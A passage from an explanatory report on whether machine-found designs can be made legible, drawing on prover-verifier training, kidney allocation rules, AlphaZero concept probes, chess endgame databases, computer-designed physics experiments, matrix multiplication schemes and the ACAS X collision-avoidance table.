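Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. By the end of the prover-verifier training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

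According to OpenAI's *prover verifier games improve legibility*, the method kept half of the improvement that came from training only for correct answers. The method reached about 60% accuracy and training only for correct answers reached about 80%, which implies that the model started at about 40%. This is a large loss, but Kirchner and colleagues think their result may overstate it, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested training a second model to rewrite the solutions, and when Kim and Lee did so, accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

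The loss in accuracy also depended on the verifier. Training with a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow, while training with one that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to solutions that were neither accurate nor clear. Stopping the correctness-only model's training sooner would also have narrowed the gap, because an earlier version would have been less accurate and more legible.

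The contractors only had to notice whether a given solution contained a mistake, not predict how the model would handle a new problem. How well a model can check solutions can also differ from how well people can. In another version of the training, verifiers became harder to fool but the contractors' accuracy didn't improve significantly, though the researchers say this pilot had design flaws. This is a reason to be cautious about Kim and Lee's result, which no people have checked.

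### Where the loss falls in kidney allocation

A study of kidney transplants shows that an average loss can hide large differences between easy and hard cases. In the United States, donated kidneys are offered to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered in 2023 never reached a patient, and many probably deteriorated while the offers went down the list. Staff can place a kidney out of sequence to save time, but doing so skips patients with higher priority.

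Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models to predict the probability p that one of a kidney's first 100 offers succeeds. They set a penalty of 1 for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 for taking an easily placed one out. The expected penalty is therefore 1 − p for staying and 0.5p for leaving, so staying is better when p is at least 2/3.

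The readable system combines a decision tree with a set of 80 rules. Each makes a decision only when its 99% confidence interval for p lies entirely on one side of 2/3. If they disagree, or if neither is confident, the system leaves the decision about the kidney to a human expert. In the study, XGBoost, an opaque model that adds up the outputs of many trees, took the expert's place.

On 21,574 test kidneys, XGBoost was right 81.5% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more than the standard score of kidney quality. The decision tree alone was 2.7 points less accurate than XGBoost, so this readable model kept nearly two thirds of the gain. The combined system was 1.4 points less accurate than XGBoost, and its average cost was 9.1% higher.

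| Which readable models were confident | Share of kidneys | Average cost with XGBoost | Average cost with readable rules | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
| Only the tree | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | 0.202 | XGBoost decided | none |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 | 9.1% |

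About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one readable model was confident. By a rough calculation from these figures, if a hospital system sent those to the opaque model as well, the extra cost would fall to about 3% and readable rules would still decide 79% of cases. The 9.1% figure is too low an estimate of the extra cost of a fully readable system, because XGBoost decided the 6.5% of cases that the rules couldn't.

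All these losses are measured against past decisions about kidneys, which may have been wrong. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the learned rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight takes kidneys out of sequence when the donor's blood shows signs of acute kidney injury, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys often do well after a transplant. An opaque model may have learned the same rule and scored well for it, so part of its advantage could come from copying questionable decisions more closely.

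A reader can see that habit in the readable rules but can still misunderstand them. One learned rule depends on whether the donor was under 65 cm tall, but the medical reason is more likely that the donor was under two years old. Pollack and colleagues leave it to future studies to find out how clinicians would interpret, trust or override the rules.

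## How far machine designs have been explained afterwards

Engineers can let a search run without requiring a readable design, then work out why the result performs well. If they usually succeed, the main loss from accepting an illegible design is time. Attempts so far have had very different results. Physicists turned one computer-designed experiment into a theory that predicts what other experiments can do. In chess, a leading expert on endings studied a database of perfect play but mastered only part of it.

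### Description, prediction and reuse

Explanations of a design can be graded by what they let people do. The lowest grade is description, which lets people say what the design does and what its main parts contribute. The next is prediction, which lets them forecast how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried. The highest is reuse, which lets them apply its principle to build something else that works for the same reason. A design is legible, as this report has used the word so far, once an explanation of it reaches prediction.

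Thompson and Layzell described most of the evolved tone circuit and could predict some of its behaviour. Massalin reached the grade of reuse when he turned part of his four-instruction sign function into a standard trick. Reuse is the hardest grade to reach by luck, because a design based on a false principle usually won't work. Copying a design or improving it by trial and error doesn't count as reuse, because neither requires knowing the principle.

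### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so nobody taught it ideas such as king safety. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether its neural network had developed such ideas anyway. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion on the team, studied how AlphaZero's play changed during training.

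The researchers fed the network positions from 100,000 human games and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They also needed a way to calculate each human concept from the board. Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation supplied many of these calculations, and the team wrote 116 more. For each concept c, they then trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations z at one layer:

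c(s) ≈ w · z(s) + b

Here s is the position, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. A penalty on large weights keeps most of them at zero. If the probe predicts a concept much better from the tenth layer than from the raw board, the network has calculated something closely related to that concept by that layer.

McGrath's team repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training. Most concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 of its million training steps had passed, and then accuracy rose quickly. From layer to layer, accuracy usually stopped improving by the tenth of the 20 layers. In their 2021 preprint, the team also tried to predict the network's evaluation from human concepts. Material mattered most early in training, and king safety and mobility became important much later.

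One probe estimated Stockfish's total score for a position. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish accounts for such captures in its search rather than its evaluation, so AlphaZero's network had apparently learned to look a move ahead without searching.

This is only a partial description of AlphaZero, and McGrath and colleagues call their results "far from a complete understanding" of it. A probe can show that the network contains information about king safety, but not that it uses the information to choose a move. Some of the human concepts in Stockfish, including its measure of threats, were easier to detect in the network when AlphaZero was a middling player than when it was superhuman, which suggests that some of its strength comes from concepts people have no name for.

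### New concepts taught to four grandmasters

Several of the same researchers then looked for those unnamed things. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat a concept as a list of weights v on the activations at one layer, much like a probe. This time there was no human concept to train it on. They used AlphaZero's own search, which considers many lines of play and prefers one. For each position, they looked for the v with the smallest total weight that satisfied

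v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) is the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) is the same for a worse line. The result measures something that the preferred line has more of all the way along. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

Many weight lists of this kind mean nothing, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They showed another program positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if this helped the program play similar positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, and kept only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in the grandmasters'.

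In one example, most players would continue White's attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

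Four top grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for more puzzles, and finally solved a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the scores.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

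All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. If the three stages were equal in size, each test had 12 or 16 puzzles, and the percentages fit those numbers exactly. In that case, the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, and the group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The group's gain is probably more than chance, but the researchers describe no control group, so practice or an easier final set could account for some of it. The teaching also failed for one of the concepts.

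If the effect is real, the grades of explanation can be reached out of order. The grandmasters could apply some of AlphaZero's ideas in new positions, which is a kind of reuse, although nobody had managed to describe those ideas well. This helps a chess player but would help an engineering team less, because an engineer who has absorbed a design's patterns from examples can't write them down for the next person to check.

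### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame database lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, together with the best move and the result. Software builds one by working backwards from checkmate. Let d(s) be the number of single moves (by either side) that White needs to force mate from position s. A position where Black is already checkmated has d = 0. For the other positions that White can win, the software calculates

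d(s) = 1 + the smallest d White can reach, if White is to move

d(s) = 1 + the largest d Black can reach, if Black is to move

until no values change. Positions that never get a value are ones White can't win. The method is simple and its answers are exact, but they come without reasons. The database can show that a king move wins in 50 moves and that the square next to it only draws, and there is nothing further to look up.

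Chess players had long believed that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and knight. A defensive position published in 1851 seemed to secure a draw for the side with the knight. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a database of the ending and found that the bishops usually win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight.

Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wanted to know whether a person could learn the ending from the database. He thought it dangerous to automate things like air-traffic control unless people could read the rules the machine followed, and endings were a convenient place to study the problem. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending and then took a test on it. He could not master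 all of it but achieved "at least partial mastery".

They next tried two bishops against a queen, which they expected to be harder. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest solutions in the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. This required only a description of a single line, the lowest grade of explanation. Three replied, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private.

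Partial mastery can still be useful. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman paused their game in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared using published computer analysis of that ending and won. According to the same article, the databases had otherwise made little difference to grandmaster play.

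In one sense, these endings already have a complete explanation, because the rules of chess and the backwards calculation fit on a few pages and generate every entry. But two bishops against a queen has about a hundred million positions, even after allowing for symmetry, and no player can carry out the calculation at the board. People want a rule short enough to remember and quick enough to apply, but there may be no such rule, in which case they won't understand the ending however long they study it.

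### Computer-designed physics experiments

The best record of explaining machine designs afterwards comes from the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues. As a student in Vienna, Krenn wrote a program called Melvin to design experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light whose measured properties are linked. His group had failed to design an experiment that would produce a particular state of three photons. Melvin combined mirrors, beam splitters and other standard parts at random, simulated the results and saved useful combinations as new parts. It found a design, and in 2018 the group published a laboratory experiment that used one of its designs.

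Another of Melvin's designs puzzled the researchers more because it produced entanglement without the usual step of bringing the photons together. Certain crystals occasionally emit a pair of photons when a laser shines through them. Melvin had lined up several of these crystals so that the photons' paths overlapped. Someone who detects a pair can't tell which crystal it came from, and in quantum mechanics the possible origins then combine into one state. Leonard Mandel's group had used overlapping paths in 1991, but for a different purpose.

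Krenn and his colleagues turned this into a general theory in 2017. They draw each photon path as a point and each crystal as a line between two points. All the detectors fire together only when the crystals that emitted pairs cover every point exactly once. With four paths a, b, c and d, this can happen in three ways: ab with cd, ac with bd, or ad with bc. If the photons in each of these combinations have their own level (0, 1 or 2), the experiment produces

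|0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩

which means that all four photons always agree, at any of three levels. The drawing also reveals a limit. The mathematician Ilya Bogdanov proved that with six or more paths, three such combinations always bring unwanted ones with them. The same method therefore can't make the three-level state with six photons, unless someone arranges for the unwanted combinations to cancel. Nobody had to run a search to learn that.

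This explanation reached all three grades. Other groups have since built four-photon experiments based on the principle. Krenn's later design software searches over the drawings directly. It also deletes lines one at a time for as long as the experiment still works, so a person has much less to interpret.

Krenn then worked with two physicists from LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves by comparing laser beams sent along two four-kilometre arms. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes their search for better detector layouts. They turned the choice of which parts to include, normally a yes-or-no problem, into a smooth one so that the computer could improve a layout by small adjustments. They published 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed the planned next generation of detectors.

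LIGO physicist Rana Adhikari has said that the first layouts were a mess that no person could follow. The team removed the parts that did nothing, as Krenn's photon software does. One design had an extra ring, kilometres long, in which light circulated before it reached the detector. The team took months to work out that the ring reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had proposed decades earlier and nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive if its builders had known this. A detector that can sense events 10% to 15% further away covers about 33% to 52% more space. Nobody has built the design, so this gain is still a prediction.

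In the paper's conclusion, the team claims that it could "conceptualize" the designs' "working principles", but it also invites other physicists to explore the collection of 50 for further ideas. The team explained some designs in detail and left much of the collection for others to interpret.

The paper lists three conditions for this type of discovery: a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a clear objective. The simulator also helps physicists explain a design, because they can remove a mirror in the simulation and see what happens. Thompson and Layzell had no working simulation of the entire tone circuit to experiment on.

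In both of Krenn's clearest successes, physicists explained the design using an idea that had already been published. They had to recognise the idea in an unfamiliar setting, which is difficult but easier than inventing it. A design that works by a principle nobody has written about would probably take much longer to explain.

### Matrix multiplication schemes

The ordinary method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven, by multiplying sums of entries and then adding and subtracting the products. Applying his method twice gives the product of two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses complex numbers and needs only 48.

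Any scheme for small matrices also works for large ones, by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. If a k × k scheme uses r multiplications, the work for an n × n matrix grows roughly as

n^(log r / log k)

Going from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to 2.792. For matrices with 1,024 rows, that is about 10% fewer multiplications.

To check a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, a computer expands the products and compares 4,096 coefficients with the right answer. If they all match, the scheme works for any matrices it applies to, so people can predict its output perfectly. People still don't know whether a scheme with 47 multiplications exists for ordinary numbers, or how to find the best scheme for 5 × 5 matrices. A general principle would help answer those questions.

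People have improved such schemes without one. In October 2022, DeepMind announced that AlphaTensor, an earlier system, could multiply 5 × 5 matrices with 96 multiplications instead of 98, in the arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of the University of Linz got it down to 95, starting from AlphaTensor's scheme. They rewrote it repeatedly without changing what it computes. Later that year they described a method built on one such rewriting step. Write a⊗b⊗c for a product of two sums, a and b, that contributes to the outputs listed in c. Two products that share the factor a can exchange material:

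a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c)

Both sides use two multiplications. After many random exchanges, two products sometimes become similar enough to merge, which removes one multiplication. A programmer can understand every step of this method without knowing why the final scheme is so short.

Within weeks of the release of AlphaEvolve's scheme, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into an equivalent one that uses fractions instead of complex numbers. They used known symmetries of matrix multiplication. These symmetries explain much about how schemes relate to each other, but not why one with 48 multiplications exists.

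Schemes that people find can be just as hard to explain. Strassen's had no obvious origin, and mathematicians kept publishing new explanations of it for decades. In 2017, nearly 50 years after it appeared, Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore derived it in a few lines from the symmetry of an equilateral triangle. Their derivation extends to matrices of every size, but for 3 × 3 and larger matrices it produces schemes that are less efficient than the best ones known.

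### The work each explanation took

Researchers seldom report the hours they spend on an explanation, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Design | Work that went into explaining it | What people could then do |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's familiar concepts | Probes for over 100 human concepts at every layer | Describe part of what the network represents |
| AlphaZero's new concepts | Automatic extraction and filtering, then lessons for four grandmasters | Find more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions, without a written rule |
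| Two bishops against a knight | Study by a leading expert with the full database | Play part of the ending correctly |
| Overlapping photon paths | Analysis by specialists, then a new mathematical theory | Predict limits and build other experiments |
| Gravitational-wave detector with a ring | Months of work by specialists | Say how it reduces noise |
| 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications | Automatic proof, then weeks to find a simpler equivalent | Predict every output, but not find the next scheme |

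In nearly all of these cases, experts needed a lot of time to explain the designs, and computers can produce new ones much faster. If each of the 50 detectors took three months to explain, one team would need more than 12 years, and the search could produce another 50 long before then. Even if each design is eventually explained, most of the designs available at any moment could still be unexplained.

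Pruning and probing can be partly automated, which would reduce the backlog of unexplained designs. The slow step in the physics cases was recognising what the parts left after pruning had in common with known theory. Language models may become good at this because they are trained on the theory, but somebody would still need to check that their explanations were correct.

### Missing failures and false explanations

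The published cases probably make explanation look easier than it is, because a physicist who spends a year failing to understand a detector has little to publish. The 13 grandmasters' failure is a rare exception, recorded in the final report of an army-funded project. Also, before teaching any concepts to people, Schut and colleagues discarded those that another program couldn't learn. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means we can't tell from their result what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

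Published explanations can also be wrong. Michie and Hayes-Michie note that experts feel sure they can state the rules they work by, but are usually wrong about this. For neural networks, McGrath and colleagues cite a study of methods that highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the network. Some of these methods produced the same highlights whether or not the network had been trained, so the highlights can't have depended on anything it had learned. McGrath and colleagues' own probes for concepts in AlphaZero passed this test, because they were much less accurate on an untrained network, but that doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses those concepts.

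*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by what it lets people do. It criticizes journals and conferences for accepting new methods of explaining networks without any demonstration that the explanations are useful. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. The paper lists the grandmaster study among the work with demonstrated benefits. That seems generous, since the study had only four players and no control group, but it did measure whether people could do something new.

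An explanation can also be useful without being true, since a false account of the detector's ring might still prompt a physicist to try a better mirror. Explanations would be more convincing if the people offering them had to predict how the design would respond to changes they had not yet simulated, and then published how often they were right. Roycroft took a test much like this against the database, and his score is one of the few measurements of how much an explainer understood.

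## Explanation before use, or proof and testing in its place

Physicists could spend months explaining the gravitational-wave detector with the extra ring because nobody was waiting to build it. A company with a faster chip, or a hospital with a better diagnostic program, has to decide what to do while the design is still unexplained. It could wait for an explanation before using the design (explain-first), start using it once tests look good and look for an explanation afterwards (explain-later), or do without an explanation and rely on proof, trials and monitoring (prove-and-monitor).

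### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who had experts study chess endings from a database, and Rory Johnston argued at length in *The Creative Computer* (1984) that people should have an explanation of how a system works before they use it. Their first examples are machines that people had designed. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes, and a presidential commission blamed the operators' confusion for turning a containable fault into a serious accident. At a Dutch steel mill, output fell after the owners installed a highly automated rolling line in 1975. The operators didn't fully understand the control programs and stepped in too late, so tests of the machinery alone would have missed the loss.

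Michie and Johnston's main example is the table behind a chess program that Ken Thompson showed at a conference in Toronto in 1977. The program defended with king and rook against king and queen by looking up its moves in this table, which covered about four million positions. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the side with the queen and repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending, but the program kept separating them. When Berliner and Day wanted to know why, Thompson could only tell them that the move was in the table.

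Michie and Johnston ask readers to imagine a similar table running air traffic control. Two supervisors see it do something as strange as separating the king and rook, and must decide whether it has broken down. A look-up table gives them too little information to judge, while a program that searches ahead gives them too much, because it can print every line it considered, possibly a million of them. The "human window" is the range in between, where a program stores and calculates amounts a person could also handle. Michie and Johnston want designers to aim for this range from the start, and they accept that this must reduce performance. They think society can accept the loss because machines, unlike people, keep getting cheaper.

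Danny Kopec, a chess master, wrote his Edinburgh thesis under Michie on human and machine representations of knowledge, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In 1983 the two wrote a report for the European Commission, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*. They warned that a program can give correct answers and still be dangerous, because people can't check or correct knowledge stored in a form that matches none of their own concepts.

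Work on chess endings also produced a partial remedy. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learned decision trees from examples, and his best hand-written program for one ending was about 30% less efficient than ID3's tree. On a harder problem the difference grew to 400%. But chess experts could make little sense of the trees. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett then had an expert break an ending into smaller questions with familiar names, and ID3 learned a small tree for each. The resulting trees were accurate and readable, but producing them took an expert's time.

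Michie and Johnston insist on understanding a program when the problem is hard enough to need people and machines working together, or when lives or the economy depend on the answer. They see little need to look inside a program that schedules jobs better than a manager and does what the manager wants. For systems that many people rely on, they suggest that authorities might one day refuse to certify programs nobody can follow.

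### Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards

A company could appear to satisfy a rule requiring explanation before use by attaching an explanation to an opaque model. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is often harmful. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and it could replace the first if the two always agreed. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

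Even an imitation that makes the same predictions as the original model may explain them incorrectly. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could use race instead and still predict well. An explanation based on the imitation would then wrongly give race as the reason for a defendant's score. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted its own model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Its better-known finding, that the score's errors differed between black and white defendants, didn't depend on that model.

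On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the answers, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects many don't know this. They could see such an omission at once if they had the three rules in front of them. But experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin says people could interpret it if its owner published it, so the case is better evidence against secrecy than against machine-found designs.

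Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, so the ban would sacrifice no performance. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods, which most comparisons of machine-found designs omit. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time, and that a ban applied too broadly could discourage useful products. She has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, but her experience is a weaker guide to microwave circuits because it is mainly with courts, hospitals, power grids and loans, where the data already have meaningful labels.

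*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, replies to critics of this kind of explanation. It argues that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system and make doctors and AI more accurate together. Researchers can test this by comparing doctors who see the explanations with doctors who don't. Even if the explanations improve average accuracy, a doctor who believes a false one could still harm a patient.

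### Using a design first and explaining it later

The best argument for using something before anyone can explain it is that waiting can also do harm. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of substances called prostaglandins. A rule requiring an explanation first would have kept aspirin from patients for 70 years. The explanation still helped researchers develop new painkillers and understand why low doses of aspirin prevent blood clots.

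Using designs first also shows which ones are worth explaining, since many will turn out to be too fragile or too expensive to matter. Experts can save time by studying only the ones people want to keep using, and they will have records of odd behaviour to work from.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues for judging systems by their results. Designers of early expert systems, which gave advice from stored rules, wanted them to justify that advice with causal knowledge of the field. London replies that medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, although researchers are still uncertain why it works. When causal knowledge is this incomplete, London thinks verifying that a treatment or prediction is reliable can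 matter more than explaining it.

Explanations can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with a higher risk of death. A rule requiring an explanation before use would have allowed these drugs. They did suppress irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 researchers stopped part of a randomised trial early because more than twice as many patients were dying on two of the drugs as on placebo.

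Doctors' reluctance to use an opaque program is weak evidence against it. London says in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. But an accurate program that doctors ignore may help patients less than a slightly worse one that doctors trust. A 2025 review by Blackman finds convincing reasons to discourage black boxes that act on their own, but not to reject every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

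The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a program's accuracy can drop when a hospital buys a new scanner. Rudin cites a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which describes the equipment and not the patient's condition. The network might have passed a trial at hospitals that used portable machines mainly for the sickest patients, and then failed elsewhere. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, and they could approve a program only for particular equipment, patients and decisions.

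### ACAS X and the rules it replaces

People in aviation have already had to decide whether to accept a table much like the one Michie and Johnston feared. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a computed table. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe how they and their colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

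TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and calculates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both figures are small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming the pilots respond after five seconds, and chooses whichever gives more separation. These steps are easy to follow, but engineers have added many special rules and settings. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, call the resulting logic difficult to modify. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), the laboratory's James Kuchar describes TCAS as "extremely successful but also very rigid".

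Rigid rules in the collision-avoidance system TCAS contributed to a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, that killed 71 people in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to, and TCAS kept telling the second crew to descend. People could read the rules, but the rules wrongly assumed that pilots would follow TCAS's advice.

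### How the table is calculated

For ACAS X, people write a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, with a probability for each possibility. They also set the costs: a very large one for a near mid-air collision, a small one for each alert, and others for reversing or strengthening the advice. Let J_k(s) be the expected cost from situation s when the aircraft could collide in k seconds. At k = 0, this is the collision cost if they are at the same height and zero if they are safely apart. The software then works backwards:

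J_k(s) = min over advice a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J_{k−1}(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that advice a leads from situation s to situation s′ a second later. The table records the advice with the lowest expected cost.

In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 20. If the risk of collision without an alert is 1%, the expected penalty for giving no alert is 100. If telling the pilot to climb cuts the risk to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 20 + 10 = 30, so the table selects "climb". If the risk without an alert is only 0.1%, the expected penalty for giving no alert is 10, which is less than the penalty for the alert itself, so the table selects no alert.

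The real calculation covers up to ten million situations and takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The finished table is about 300 megabytes. Once a second, the aircraft's computer estimates where both aircraft probably are and looks up the best advice. Thompson filled his chess table in much the same way, except that the outcome of a chess move doesn't depend on chance.

Engineers can update ACAS X by recalculating its table, without rewriting the code that reads it. The FAA's *A Parallel Simulation Approach to ACAS X Development* (2019) lists a simpler development process among the aims of the programme, which began in 2009.

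### What the tests found

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the two systems in simulation.

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | 47% lower |
| Alerts of all kinds | 40% fewer |
| Alerts when aircraft deliberately pass 500 feet apart in height | 56% fewer |
| Alerts when aircraft deliberately pass 1,000 feet apart in height | 78% fewer |
| Alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways | 38% more |

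TCAS left about 9% of the risk that aircraft would face with no system, and ACAS X left 4.8%. The paper also states the improvement as 54%, but that appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained with ACAS X. Its alert counts for each type of encounter suggest that total alerts fell by about a third, not 40%, though the two figures may come from different sets of encounters.

Accident records can't confirm the improvement in safety, because collisions are too rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet airliners at one collision every 100 million flight hours. At that rate, there would be about ten collisions in a billion flight hours, and a 47% reduction would lower that to about five, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

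The developers therefore relied on several kinds of simulation. They replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters, generated others from a statistical model of US airspace, and simulated particular procedures, deliberately including mistakes by pilots and controllers. They also tested unlikely encounters that are especially hard to resolve. The radar recordings came only from encounters in which TCAS had alerted, so they couldn't show needless ACAS X alerts when TCAS had stayed silent. This favoured ACAS X on false alarms, though the encounters generated from the statistical model could show such alerts.

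Experts reviewed the results, changed the system and tested it again, over six rounds. The extra alerts near parallel runways occurred because the developers had left approaches to those runways out of the model, since they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake.

The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013, using the new logic with existing TCAS sensors so that any difference would come from the logic. In 2018, the standards organisations RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version, and the FAA then issued an order letting manufacturers seek approval for their equipment. Versions for drones and helicopters use the same approach. *ACAS X*, published by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of simulated flight hours of testing.

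Other researchers checked the system mathematically. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), Genin, Schmidt and colleagues used software that calculates the probability of an outcome over every path in a model, not just the encounters included in a simulation. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved which advice would keep two aircraft apart under stated assumptions about their movement. They found situations where the advice from a version of ACAS X conflicted with their theorem.

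Proof can help even when people can't read a design. The tables for large drones used so much memory that researchers trained neural networks to imitate them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the networks had certain safety properties for every input in a given range. For other properties, they found inputs that made a network fail. Each result covers only the property the researchers thought to specify.

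### How much of the table people can explain

Kochenderfer and colleagues drew diagrams of the advice from a much simplified version of the table. A small notch in the diagrams surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed the system delaying an alert even though another aircraft was approaching at almost the same height. The delay gives time to see which aircraft will end up higher. An immediate alert might be unnecessary, or might send the pilot the wrong way and force a reversal. TCAS has no such delay, but engineers could presumably write a rule for one now that they understand its purpose.

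The simplified table also gives no advice in the last five seconds, because its model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. When the model allowed immediate responses, the alerts moved closer to the moment of collision. The developers had predicted this, so this aspect of the table is understandable.

Engineers can't make such predictions for every entry in the full table. The table's advice depends on more combinations of circumstances than a two-dimensional diagram can show, and on an average over more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe. Engineers understand the objective, the model and the calculation, and can explain some patterns in the results. For the rest, they have to run the calculation again, much as the designers of the evolved antenna had to rerun their simulator.

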